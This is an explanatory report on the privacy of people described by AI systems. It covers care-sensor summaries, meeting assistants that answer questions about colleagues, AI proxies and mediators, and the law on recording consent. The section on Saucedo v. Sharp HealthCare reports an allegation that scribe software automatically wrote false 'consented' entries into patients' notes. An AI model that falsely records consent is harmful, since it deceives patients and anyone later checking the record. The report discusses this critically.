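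They then recruited an 81-year-old woman and her son, who lived 20 minutes away. She was healthy and independent, so this was a test under easy conditions. A watch and 33 sensors in her apartment recorded her movements, and a language model turned the data into a summary each morning. She had about an hour to delete sentences or block the whole summary. If she did nothing, it went to her son. Over three months, she opened 96 per cent of the summaries and he opened 90 per cent.

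She first complained that the summaries were inaccurate, but when she went through them with the researchers, she found almost no false statements. She said the overall impression "makes it look like I do absolutely nothing". One summary had described her as "mostly sedentary" and probably preparing snacks. She walked her dog three times a day, but nearly all the sensors were indoors, so her kitchen provided far more data than her walks. The researchers told the model to mention when she left the apartment, which helped.

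The researchers later tried to correct the model by giving it the mother's usual routine, but this led it to report an afternoon nap when she had been at the doctor's. She wrote to her son that perhaps the summary should just say that "mom woke up" alive, and he took this as a joke.

She worried that comments about her heart rate would alarm him, and deleted a sentence about a spike, but he found the comments interesting rather than alarming. She told the researchers that he had never really said whether he found the summaries useful. So her concern was more about how he would see her than about secrecy, and the reports gave her no way to find out what he thought.

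She deleted ten sentences in all, on three days. She may have been content with the rest, or she may have found it a chore to check a report every morning. The son realised that a short report might mean she had removed something, and said he wouldn't mind. A more anxious relative might mind and start asking her what she had taken out.

The summaries were about her but addressed to her son, so each morning she read about "your loved one". This was useful, if awkward, because she saw exactly what he would see. A friendlier version addressed to her might have said "You had a quiet day at home", and she could have approved it without learning that he would read "mostly sedentary".

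This safeguard depends on the person having a good memory. The mother knew she had been at the doctor's, but Arthur might not remember where he had been, so an hour's silence from him would be weak evidence that he agreed to send the report. Li and colleagues expect the balance of power to be more delicate in families affected by dementia, and leave open which version a relative should receive when a person's account conflicts with the sensor data. If the front door opened at three in the morning and Arthur says he was asleep, his daughter probably needs to know both. To include his answer, the device would have to ask him before writing to her.

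## What does an assistant owe the people discussed in a meeting?

At work, an AI's account of somebody can reach a dozen colleagues at once. Meeting assistants summarise the discussion and list who promised to do what. Participants can also ask the assistant about a colleague in the same room, who may never find out that anyone asked. That colleague often has more at stake than the person asking, who may be her manager.

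### Who gets the notes and who can ask questions

Microsoft Teams and Google Meet each offer one assistant that writes for the group and another that answers people privately. Zoom has a private note-taker too.

| Tool | Who starts it | Who sees what it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator (Teams) | An organiser or presenter with a licence | Everyone in the meeting except external participants |
| Copilot (Teams) | Participants, if the organiser's settings allow it | The person who asked |
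| Take notes for me (Meet) | Anyone from the host's organisation, unless the host reserves it | By default, invited guests from that organisation |
| Ask Gemini (Meet) | Starts by itself once two people have joined | The person who asked |
| My notes (Zoom) | The participant who wants notes | That participant, who can choose to share them |

Microsoft lets any participant edit Facilitator's notes during or after the meeting. A participant who finds an error about herself can correct it, though a colleague can change it back. Microsoft says questions to Facilitator go into the meeting chat, where every participant can see them and the answers. Facilitator also alerts absent people if others keep mentioning them. People who are present get no such alert, presumably because they can hear what others say about them.

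People in a meeting can't see what the others type to Copilot. Microsoft describes this as a "private chat", and one of the prompts it suggests is for finding holes in a named participant's argument. Somebody could send that prompt while the participant is still speaking, and she wouldn't know that Copilot had helped with the objections he then raised.

Products differ in what they show latecomers. If Copilot is active, Teams offers a summary to anyone who joins more than five minutes late, so a man whose colleagues discussed him before he arrived might read about it. A Zoom host can prevent this by limiting each participant's questions to the part of the meeting after they joined, according to a guide from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Zoom's private notes stay with the person who took them unless that person shares them, according to CCC TechConnect's *AI Companion Features*.

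Google says its shared notes go to people on the calendar invitation, whether or not they attended. A director who skipped the meeting may therefore receive the summary, while a stand-in who spoke but wasn't invited doesn't. Hosts can restrict the notes to themselves and their co-hosts unless an administrator has fixed the setting, an option announced in Google's *New admin controls for "Take notes for me" sharing settings* (2026). In a trial version for face-to-face meetings, somebody puts a phone on the table and Google sends the notes to whoever turned the feature on. The others depend on that person to find out what was written about them.

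According to Google, Ask Gemini draws on live captions and on any emails, documents and calendar entries that the asker has permission to view. If a manager privately asks about an employee, the answer could therefore combine what she has just said with what she wrote to him last month. If the employee turns off Google's "smart features", she can no longer ask questions herself, but others can still use the tool to analyse what she says. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes, "including about people". It doesn't keep the captions after the meeting, and the asker's own history disappears if he reloads the page. This limits how much information about the employee accumulates, but it also makes a wrong answer about her harder to trace.

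Microsoft restricts some of the judgements Copilot can make about people. Copilot used to infer meeting participants' emotions and evaluate them from their words, but in December 2024 administrators got a setting to block this for chosen users, according to *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024). *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the block now covers every Teams user. For example, Copilot declines to comment if somebody asks who made the most positive contribution to a meeting, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. The restriction may not catch a question such as "Why is the project late?", which doesn't call for an opinion of anybody, though the answer can still amount to a judgement of one person.

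### Why is the project late?

Suppose Colin manages a team of six that is two weeks late moving a company's customer records to a new database. At the weekly meeting he asks the assistant aloud, "Why is this late?" The assistant can search transcripts of earlier meetings, and the most relevant line comes from Denise, who is sitting opposite him. Last Tuesday she said, "The test data isn't ready yet, that one's with me." The transcripts don't include a corridor conversation a month ago, when Colin lent Denise to another team for ten days.

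Colin is a principal and the natural person for the assistant to answer, and the answer will be about Denise. The assistant could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What the assistant says |
|---|---|
| Name her to the group | "The move is late because Denise hasn't finished the test data." |
| Ask her | "Denise, on Tuesday you said the test data wasn't ready. What is it waiting for?" |
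| Give the cause without a name | "The move can't start until the test data is ready, and on Tuesday it wasn't." |
| Answer Colin privately | On his screen: "Denise had the test data and hadn't finished it by Tuesday." |

Naming Denise gives Colin a quick answer, but it goes beyond the evidence. Her remark establishes that she had the task, and the assistant's "because" makes that the reason for the delay. She can object, but only after five colleagues have heard the accusation, and to defend herself she would have to say that Colin took her off the job. She may decide it's safer to accept the blame. The assistant could say more carefully that Denise had the test data on Tuesday and that it doesn't know what held her up. That would be accurate, but it would still single her out in reply to a question about causes.

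Asking her is the most direct way to get the missing fact, because she knows it. Colin waits a few seconds longer for a better answer, and she gets to speak before anyone has accused her. But she can't easily decline. A question from the boss's software in front of the whole team may feel like a summons, and if she hesitates, people may take it as an admission. Asking "What is it waiting for?" instead of "Why haven't you finished it?" can reduce the pressure a little by making the question about the data rather than her.

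The answer without a name is as accurate as the transcripts allow, and it responds to Colin's question, which was why, not who. Everybody on a team of six probably knows who has the test data, so the answer won't hide her identity, but it avoids publicly blaming her and lets her explain now or talk to Colin after the meeting. It doesn't invite her to speak, though. A vaguer answer, such as "There were delays in preparation", would be useless to Colin. If he then asks who has the test data, the assistant should tell him, because the team already knows how it divided up the work and refusing would make that seem secret.

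A private answer makes sense when Colin is entitled to know something the team isn't, such as that an employee has been in hospital. Here it shuts out the person most likely to correct the mistake. Colin might remember the corridor conversation, or he might take the wrong explanation into Denise's next appraisal. He also asked his question aloud, so if the assistant says "I've sent you the answer", everyone will wonder whom it concerns. If he had typed the question to Copilot or Ask Gemini instead, nobody else would have known there was anything to correct.

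The best reply probably gives the cause without naming anyone, then asks an open question: "The move can't start until the test data is ready, and on Tuesday it wasn't. Does anyone know what it's waiting for?" Either Denise or a colleague who remembers that she was away can answer. The assistant shouldn't always avoid names, though. If Denise had mentioned the loan at an earlier meeting, the assistant should say that work on the test data stopped while she was helping the other team, because leaving her out would protect Colin more than her.

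The assistant could also contact Denise privately before answering. Research on group chats gives this some support. That research, cited in a 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues on speaking by proxy, found that private prompts from an agent were more effective and better received than public ones. But with Colin waiting, Denise would have only seconds to type a reply. Asking her first is more practical for a written status report, where the assistant could ask her on Monday what to say about the test data on Tuesday.

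### What the summary leaves behind

Suppose Denise explains about the loan and Colin accepts her explanation. The assistant might still write "Migration delayed: test data outstanding (Denise)" in its notes. That is accurate, but a director who missed the meeting and reads it will probably blame her.

People can dislike an accurate summary of themselves, like the mother whose daily reports made her look idle. At work, an unflattering summary may also affect someone's pay. But colleagues who attended the meeting can check the notes against their memory, which the mother's son couldn't do because he hadn't seen her day.

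Relying on transcripts also favours people who say little. The assistant found Denise because she had been open about unfinished work, and it would have missed a colleague who was just as far behind but kept quiet. If employees notice this, they may stop mentioning problems early, and Colin's next project could be even later.

Summaries could reduce the problem by recording causes alongside names, so that the line reads "Test data outstanding; Denise was on loan to another team for ten days." For some users, Google's notes can list decisions with labels such as "Aligned" and "Disagreed". A similar label for disputed explanations would help readers who weren't there. It would also help to send the draft to everyone it names before anyone else, though somebody would then have to settle arguments about the wording.

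### What developers tell assistants to do in groups

When OpenAI launched group chats in November 2025, it said in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* that it had taught the model to follow the conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. Members can mention "ChatGPT" when they want an answer. Deciding when to respond was difficult for models in tests on meeting transcripts, but a written chat at least shows who sent each message.

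ChatGPT doesn't use anybody's personal memory in a group chat or create new memories from it. If Colin has spent weeks complaining to ChatGPT about Denise, it shouldn't bring those complaints into a group chat with her. When somebody turns an existing private chat into a group, ChatGPT copies the conversation for the group and keeps the original separate. The copy might include complaints about Denise, so Colin should check the chat before he adds her.

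Each ChatGPT reply counts towards the usage limit of the person it responds to, and that person's subscription determines which models are available. The system therefore has to pick an addressee for every reply, if only for accounting. When Colin asks why the move is late, the answer uses up some of his allowance, though it may have worse consequences for Denise. OpenAI also reduces sensitive content for everyone in the chat if one member is under 18, so ChatGPT does sometimes adapt a reply to someone other than the person who asked.

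Another set of instructions comes with OpenClaw, software for running an AI agent that can read its owner's files and email and take part in the owner's chats. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the default version used in the study. It tells the agent that having access to its owner's "stuff" doesn't mean sharing it, and that in groups it is a participant, "not their voice, not their proxy".

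OpenClaw has since changed the wording of its *AGENTS.md template*, which now tells the agent to take part "as yourself by default", but to send or post messages for the owner on request and include only what the owner intends for that audience. The new rule is more practical, since people want agents to send messages for them, but it also makes it more important to show who is speaking. If Colin's agent writes "The test data is holding everything up" in the team chat, Denise needs to know whether that conclusion came from her manager or from his software.

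The template also bars the agent from loading its long-term memory file in group chats, but not its daily notes or a separate file about the owner, which can include his relationships and current projects. The agent could therefore still have access to a remark about Denise while chatting with her. A general instruction not to share private data should stop the agent from repeating the remark, but only if the agent recognises it as private. It would be safer not to load the remark at all.

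Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the file describing an agent's personality affected its behaviour more than its operating rules did. They measured things like post length and how often an agent disagreed. Their results can't show whether agents follow the rule about proxies, and the other members of the network were mostly agents.

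### Letting software say it for you

Some people would welcome a proxy in a meeting. Denise might want the team to know about the loan without having to say, in front of Colin, that he caused the delay. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for such moments. Participants sit around a real table wearing headsets that show them all the same virtual character, Bob. A participant who doesn't want to speak up can privately choose whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, then pick a topic and one of three suggested points. A language model rewords the point to fit the discussion. Bob waits for a pause of 1.2 seconds, raises his hand and makes the point without saying whose it is.

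Sixteen students in four groups tried this and an anonymous text board, using one for each of two tasks. In one task they chose a university president from three candidates, and each student had some information the others lacked. In the other they ranked 15 items for surviving a shipwreck. Eight students said they had used Bob for something they hadn't said aloud, compared with three for the board, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was also no reliable difference on any of the 13 main questionnaire measures, which included how safe people felt.

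The conversations were more encouraging. Bob spoke 13 times in the three sessions that produced usable records, and three of those remarks led to exchanges among several people. When he raised a concern about drinking water, four students began calculating quantities and discussing how to collect it. None of the six posts on the text board led to a similar exchange. One student said the posts were easy to overlook, but "when the agent speaks ... you can't really overlook it".

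The students also ran into problems that would matter more at work. Bob sometimes spoke after the discussion had moved on. He once expanded a student's point into a longer claim. The student marked it as only partly correct, but the system had no way to retract it publicly. Another student felt uncomfortable and rejected when the group dismissed an opinion Bob had voiced for her, even though the others didn't know it was hers.

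Anonymity seems to have held up fairly well. Of the 14 students the researchers asked about it directly, only one reported working out who had made a remark, by noticing who wasn't talking at the time. Anonymity would protect Denise much less, because if Bob announces that the person preparing the test data was on loan for ten days, everybody will know that came from her.

A proxy could also work against Denise. A colleague could have Bob ask whether the test data is the real problem, and she would have to defend herself without knowing who had raised it. Shen and colleagues recognise this risk but did not see it happen in their study. They suggest limiting repeated remarks from one person or revealing afterwards who made them, and acknowledge that both would make the system less useful to people who are afraid to speak. A stricter rule seems reasonable for remarks about someone at the table.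 The proxy could raise problems with the plan anonymously but require a name before it criticises a colleague.

### When an assistant should step in

If the discussion of the delay turns into an argument, the assistant might try to help without being asked. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI mediators improve negotiations among several parties. It used six scenarios from Harvard Law School's negotiation training, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer bargain over a new medicine. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties, either with instructions to compete, avoid contentious topics or accommodate one another, or with no assigned style.

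A simple mediator decided for itself when and how to speak. A "socially intelligent" one first looked for problems such as misunderstandings or anger, scored how badly the discussion needed help, and then compared three possible interventions. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated how far the parties agreed on each topic. The table shows how many percentage points average agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten, over 30 conversations for each combination.

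| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding contentious topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator helped when the parties were competing, but when they were avoiding difficult topics, agreement rose most without any mediator. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. This gives the assistant in Colin's meeting a reason for restraint, because people may be avoiding Denise's name on purpose. They may plan to deal with the test data first and talk to her later, and an assistant that insists on identifying the "root cause" would disrupt that plan.

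No humans took part in these negotiations, and simulated parties can't feel humiliated or hold a grudge afterwards. GPT-4.1 supplied both the mediators in this comparison and the agreement scores, although human judges agreed with its ranking of more and less agreeable passages in 91 per cent of cases. The smaller differences in the table may be noise.

Agreement is also a doubtful goal when the discussion is about one of the people in it. Interventions that GPT-4.1 rated as more skilful were no more likely to speed up agreement, and agreement often fell after a good one. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because a good mediator brings hidden disagreements into the open. If five people agree that Denise caused the delay and she gives in, the agreement score rises. If the assistant asks what was holding up the test data and she mentions the loan, the score may drop because Colin now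 has something to dispute.

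## What must people in the room be told, and can they refuse?

Denise can correct the notes about her only if she knows that software is taking them. Recording law gives some people in a room a right to know that they are being recorded and to refuse. But legislators wrote most of it with hidden microphones and tapped telephones in mind, and it protects people who speak, whether or not the conversation is about them.

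### One-party and all-party consent

US federal law requires only one-party consent, so anyone taking part in a conversation may record it, or let somebody else record it, without asking the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. More than a dozen states require all-party consent, according to the law firm McDermott. In those states, which include California and Pennsylvania, everybody in a private conversation must agree before it can lawfully be recorded. New York generally requires one party's consent, according to CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2025).

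The table applies the two rules to a medical visit in which only the clinician has agreed to the recording.

| Person | One-party consent | All-party consent |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur's daughter, who answers questions | The clinician may record her | She must agree |
| A child who is the patient | The clinician may record the child | The child is a party too, and a parent normally agrees on the child's behalf |
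| A nurse who walks in and speaks to the clinician | The clinician may record the nurse | The nurse must agree, or the clinician must pause the recording |
| Arthur and his daughter, alone while the clinician is out | Recording them may be unlawful | Recording them may be unlawful |
| Arthur's wife, at home | She has no say | She has no say |

The person who consents to a recording has to be part of the conversation. If the neurologist leaves the scribe running while she fetches a form, it may record Arthur's daughter telling him that she can't go on like this. The neurologist isn't part of that exchange, so her consent probably doesn't cover it, even in New York, where one party's consent is enough.

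In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a US federal appeals court accepted that a parent could consent on a child's behalf to the taping of the child's phone calls, if the parent had reasonable grounds for thinking it necessary for the child's best interests. An AI scribe is far less intrusive than secret taping, but it is also harder to justify as necessary. A 15-year-old may object for reasons she won't give in front of her mother, so the doctor should ask for her consent as well.

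Arthur's wife has no say under either rule because she isn't a party to the conversation, although she may lose her lift to the shops as a result of it. Arthur is probably a party even if he stays silent for ten minutes, since he is there and the visit is his. But if everyone is already talking over him, they may easily forget to ask him.

Gerke and Simon argue that the rules on informed consent to treatment probably don't require American doctors to mention an AI scribe, because it isn't a treatment and plays no part in the doctor's decisions. California requires clinics to tell patients when AI has written a message to them about their care, unless a clinician has reviewed it. Only a few states specifically require disclosure of ambient AI, according to JUCM.

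Consent to a recording can also be limited to one purpose. Gerke and Simon describe a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal Wiretap Act. A patient who agrees to a scribe "to help with my notes" hasn't obviously agreed to let its supplier train software on her voice.

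### Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

In November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, over its use of a scribe called Abridge. He alleges that he discovered the recording only when he read the notes from his appointment that July, de Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. He also alleges that the notes stated he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented", though nobody had asked him, and that the software inserted such statements automatically.

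Saucedo also alleges that when he complained, the clinic apologised and told him the audio might stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. They want damages, corrected records and an order against using the scribe without proper consent. Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that California law allows $5,000 for each violation. Sharp declined to comment on the case.

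*Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, by the lawyers Farley and Saladrigas (2026), still listed Saucedo's case among those to watch in May 2026, along with a similar Californian case, *Stewart v. Kurien*. No court appears to have ruled on Saucedo's allegations since.

If he is right about the notes, falsely recording consent may be worse than failing to ask for it. A line about consent is supposed to let a patient or a court check later that somebody asked. If a template adds the line to every note, it doesn't show that anyone did. A clinic could test its records by counting refusals, because thousands of notes with no refusals would suggest that clinicians weren't asking or weren't recording the answers.

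The audio may not settle such a dispute either, because a clinician who follows the rules asks for consent before starting the recording. She could ask again once the scribe is running, but the patient may not be able to get the recording. According to the AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington state court decided that a patient had no right to the ambient recording of her telehealth visit.

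Other patients have sued over the same product. Patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare in California filed a proposed class action in April 2026, according to TechTarget. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on another under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a parent alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital never mentioned the scribe, and that Abridge used children's conversations to improve its products. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputed the allegations (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). Ohio generally requires only one party's consent, so it may matter less there than in California that the parent didn't know.

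### The Otter.ai litigation

Otter.ai makes an assistant that joins online meetings and transcribes them. Four lawsuits from August and September 2025 now form a single case in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that the assistant joined meetings automatically, recorded people who hadn't agreed, and created voiceprints to recognise them in later meetings. They also allege that Otter trained its AI on the recordings.

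In its defence, Otter argues that it only provides a service to whoever holds the account or hosts the meeting. If so, it is like a tape recorder, and the person using it is responsible for getting any consent required. If Otter also listens for its own purposes, it may count as a third party eavesdropping on the meeting.

In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed under federal and Californian wiretapping law and Illinois's biometric data law. The court found it plausible that Otter had kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, which was enough for the eavesdropping claim to continue, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower ones but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows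 core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that several plaintiffs had failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy in their meetings. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations, which a judge assumes are true at this stage.

Courts disagree about how much a supplier must do with a conversation before it counts as an eavesdropper. Farley and Saladrigas describe a Californian ruling against the call-analysis company Invoca, in which the judge thought it was enough that a company could use callers' words for its own purposes. In Illinois, another judge dismissed a federal claim over a system that would have seemed no different to a patient on the phone. It used AI to transcribe calls to dental clinics, and the judge reasoned that listening was an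 essential part of the phone service the supplier sold.

### Telling the principal

Otter's privacy policy makes its customers responsible for getting consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs object that few participants see the policy. The customer is the principal and receives the terms, settings and warnings. If Colin, the customer, accepts the terms but forgets to tell Denise, another participant, she won't know about them even though Otter informed him.

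Otter's assistant appears in the list of participants, but Granola, a rival note-taker, takes sound directly from the user's computer, so nothing joins the call. The plaintiffs in a suit filed on 30 July 2026 quote Granola's promise on its website that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a watermark to alert the others, but both are off by default, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). Granola hadn't yet answered the suit when Barnes & Thornburg wrote about it.

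One practical reason to leave notice to the customer is that Colin knows who is in the meeting and which state's law applies, and a software company may not. But he also has the least reason to raise it, since somebody might say no. ZwillGen suggests that suppliers either get consent directly from participants or design the product so that nobody can use it without that consent. In a face-to-face meeting, the software has no count of the people present, so the second option would at best mean making Colin confirm that he has asked them.

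### Guidance in California and England

The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026), which isn't official state policy, tells clinicians to get explicit consent from everyone in the room before recording each visit. Consent can be spoken, but posting a sign on the wall isn't enough. It says anyone may refuse without penalty, and the clinician must stop recording at once if someone withdraws consent.

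The guide's model script is friendly and clear, and tells the patient that refusing won't affect today's care. But it asks only for "your permission", and the sample entry for the record mentions only the patient. A clinician who copied both would have no prompt to ask Arthur's daughter and nowhere to write down her answer. Some hospitals do ask companions. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it gets written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Kaiser Permanente also asks people who accompany patients. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* reports that clinicians in the University of Pennsylvania pilot also confirmed consent with anyone else present.

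NHS England gives clinicians a sample explanation to use with patients. Under British data protection law, health services don't usually rely on a patient's consent as their legal basis for handling information needed for care, but they still have to tell people what they are doing with it. An English clinic can therefore use the conversation about the scribe to give notice and allow objections, whereas a Californian clinic needs consent.

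Doctors in Britain differ on whether to ask patients for consent before using an AI scribe. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports answers about consent given in August 2025 by 141 general practitioners who used scribes. Only 63 per cent routinely asked for it. One relied on notices around the practice and on the consulting-room desks. Another didn't ask because she considered a scribe "just a scribing tool", no different from the Dictaphone she had always used for referral letters. The comparison is poor because a Dictaphone records only the doctor dictating the letter, while a scribe also records what the patient says and anything a relative adds.

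### The European duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must ensure that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A care device that chats to Arthur in his kitchen clearly falls under this rule.

The scribe interacts with the neurologist, who presses the button and reads the draft. It only listens to Arthur, which isn't interaction in any ordinary sense. Article 50 therefore probably protects the neurologist, who already knows about the software, and does not protect Arthur. A neighbour who sits quietly in the kitchen while the care device talks to Arthur is in much the same position as Arthur is with the scribe.

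Another part of Article 50 covers people who are merely present. Organisations that use AI to infer emotions from faces or voices, or to categorise people by their physical features, must inform everyone "exposed" to it. This rule would apply to a meeting assistant that judged Denise's mood from her voice, although the Act separately bans most emotion recognition at work. It does not apply to a scribe that only writes down words.

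The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, better protects people whom a scribe records. An organisation that collects someone's personal data must tell them who is collecting it, why, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. This rule covers Arthur and his daughter whether or not the software speaks to them. The GDPR also covers information about absent people, but it makes an exception for professional secrecy, so the clinic probably needn't tell Arthur's wife what the others said about her.

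### How many people say no

Refusal rates in clinics are very low. Of the British doctors who routinely asked for consent, 89 per cent told Blease and colleagues that no more than a tenth of patients declined. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small palliative-care pilot, two trainee doctors got consent in all 21 visits. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses at Kaiser Permanente, in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of patients refused. Kaiser informed patients through standard procedures such as signs or a spoken explanation. Where a sign is the only notice, patients who object have to raise the matter themselves, so those counted as not refusing may include people who never noticed the sign.

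Lawrence and colleagues found that people were far more reluctant when they were given more information. They surveyed 103 patients of a New York hospital system who had already experienced a scribe. After reading a brief description of the tool, 81.6 per cent agreed to its use. With details about the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, the figure fell to 55.3 per cent, or 27 fewer people.

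These patients were paid $30 to answer a survey and had no doctor waiting for a reply. They were 37 on average and mostly had degrees. The researchers didn't randomly assign them to a wording. Still, about a quarter of the sample agreed to the short version and not the long one, so the consent that clinics usually get may depend on patients not knowing much. Nearly all of them rated where the audio goes and who can hear it as important to their decision.

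Doctors often can't supply those details. The Toronto doctors whom Huang and colleagues interviewed struggled with questions about storage and access. In New York, a patient with a heavy accent asked whether the scribe would understand him. His doctor admitted she didn't know, and they didn't use it.

Clinicians also choose whom to ask. Some in New York didn't use the scribe when they had a "gut feeling" that a patient wouldn't like it. This may be considerate, but it leaves patients likely to refuse out of the statistics.

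Patients can also feel pressure to agree on the spot. One physician asked Lawrence and colleagues, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Gerke and Simon point out that a patient may fear a reputation for being difficult, and that phrases such as "most patients consent" make refusal seem odd. Someone whose insurance covers few doctors, or who has no transport, can't easily switch to a doctor who doesn't use a scribe. Arthur has waited months to see this neurologist and needs her opinion on whether he can keep his car, so he is unlikely to start the appointment by turning down something she says will help her.

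Someone other than the doctor could ask first. One patient in New York thought the receptionist should do it, so that people wouldn't feel pressured. One doctor thought it felt "sneaky" to ask at any time except just before pressing the button, and another worried that people sign forms without reading them. Lawrence and colleagues recommend giving patients information before the visit and asking for a short confirmation in the room. The confirmation then serves mainly as a last chance to say no. Lawrence and colleagues also suggest letting patients accept the scribe for some subjects and not others.

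A patient can usually stop the recording partway through, and the doctor will probably go back to typing, according to KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*. McDermott notes that the clinic must then decide whether to keep what it has recorded. Withdrawing may be too late if a supplier has already used the conversation to train a model. Granola acknowledges that data can't be removed from a model after training.

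### When the boss asks

It is hard to say no to "Everyone OK if I record this?", particularly for Denise, who is about to explain why the project is late. If she objects, Colin may wonder what she wants to hide, but he will take her silence as agreement. She could leave, but then the others would discuss her work without her.

In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer, and thinks employers should usually rely on a legal basis other than consent. That would spare Denise a meaningless question, but it could also let Colin record her without asking. She would still have a right to know about the recording, and in some circumstances to object.

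Product design can make objecting easier. According to the law firm MoFo, some note-takers let every participant pause the transcription, while others leave control to the host or subscriber. If anyone can pause it without giving a reason, and the team routinely does so for personnel matters, Denise doesn't have to object openly. Colin could also ask by private message the day before and promise to take notes by hand if anyone objects. He would know who had objected, but the other five wouldn't.

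### When a relative agrees for someone with dementia

Suppose the neurologist asks about the scribe, Arthur hesitates, and his daughter says, "That's fine, isn't it, Dad?" She has consented only to being recorded herself. A dementia diagnosis doesn't by itself give her the right to consent for him.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires professionals to assume that an adult can make a decision unless they have established that he can't. They must judge his ability separately for each decision, and only after giving him practical help with it. Arthur may be unable to weigh the risks of an operation but still able to decide whether he wants a machine listening. The neurologist can put her phone on the desk, explain in two sentences what it does and ask him to tell her what he has understood.

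If he can't decide even with help, his daughter can decide for him only if she has legal authority, for example as his attorney for health and welfare. Otherwise the neurologist must act in his best interests, taking account of his wishes and consulting his daughter. The clinic's convenience is a weak reason to record a man who keeps glancing anxiously at the phone, and he loses little if the neurologist types her notes instead.

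Arthur may also agree sensibly to the recording at ten o'clock, forget it by twenty past, and then talk freely in front of a microphone he no longer knows about. Lawrence and colleagues cite a suggestion that patients may benefit from periodic reminders, visual or otherwise, that they are being recorded. A light on the desk would help Arthur only if he remembered what it meant. The neurologist could remind him before she turns to a delicate subject, and offer again to switch the scribe off.

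### When the companion objects

Arthur might be happy with the scribe while his daughter is not. She may not want a company to have a recording of her saying that she is close to giving up. In California, the clinic can't lawfully record her side of a private conversation if she refuses. In New York it probably can, but she may say less if the clinic ignores her refusal, and the neurologist needs her account.

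Sending Arthur's daughter out of the room would protect her privacy, but he would lose the person who supplies the street names. Turning the scribe off for the whole visit would let her overrule a choice about his own medical care. The fairest solution is probably to split the visit. The neurologist can record the examination and her advice to Arthur, but pause the scribe and type notes while his daughter describes life at home. If father and daughter keep interrupting each other, this becomes clumsy and the scribe should stay off, because recording would take away his daughter's only chance to refuse, which matters more than the eye contact Arthur loses when the neurologist types.

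If Arthur objects to being recorded but his daughter wants the recording, perhaps to help her remember the advice, his refusal should prevail. The visit is about him, and the neurologist can write the advice down for her.

### A notice for each person

Everyone who hears "This conversation is being recorded" is warned but learns very little else. Arthur and his daughter need different information because the recording affects them differently, and Denise needs to know about colleagues who aren't in the room. The notices below are invented examples.

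| Person | What the clinician or manager could tell them |
|---|---|
| Arthur | "Arthur, I'd like to use a program that records us and drafts my notes. The company that makes it keeps the sound for a month. If you'd rather not, I'll type, and you'll get the same care. Shall I switch it on?" |
| His daughter | "It would record you too. What you tell me about your father may go into his notes, and he can read them. Is that all right, or shall I pause it when you talk?" |
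| A nurse who walks in | "We're recording. I'll pause it before you tell me anything." |
| Denise | "The assistant's notes go to everyone we invited, including the director. People can also ask it about the meeting privately. Any of you can pause it, and you don't have to give a reason." |

The notices for Arthur, his daughter and Denise cover what the software is doing, who will have the recording or the notes, and how to refuse. The nurse needs only a warning, because the clinician will pause the recording before she says anything. If the supplier trains its AI on recordings, Arthur and his daughter should also be told that and be able to refuse it separately. The director's name matters more to Denise than the software company's, but a patient may care most about the company.

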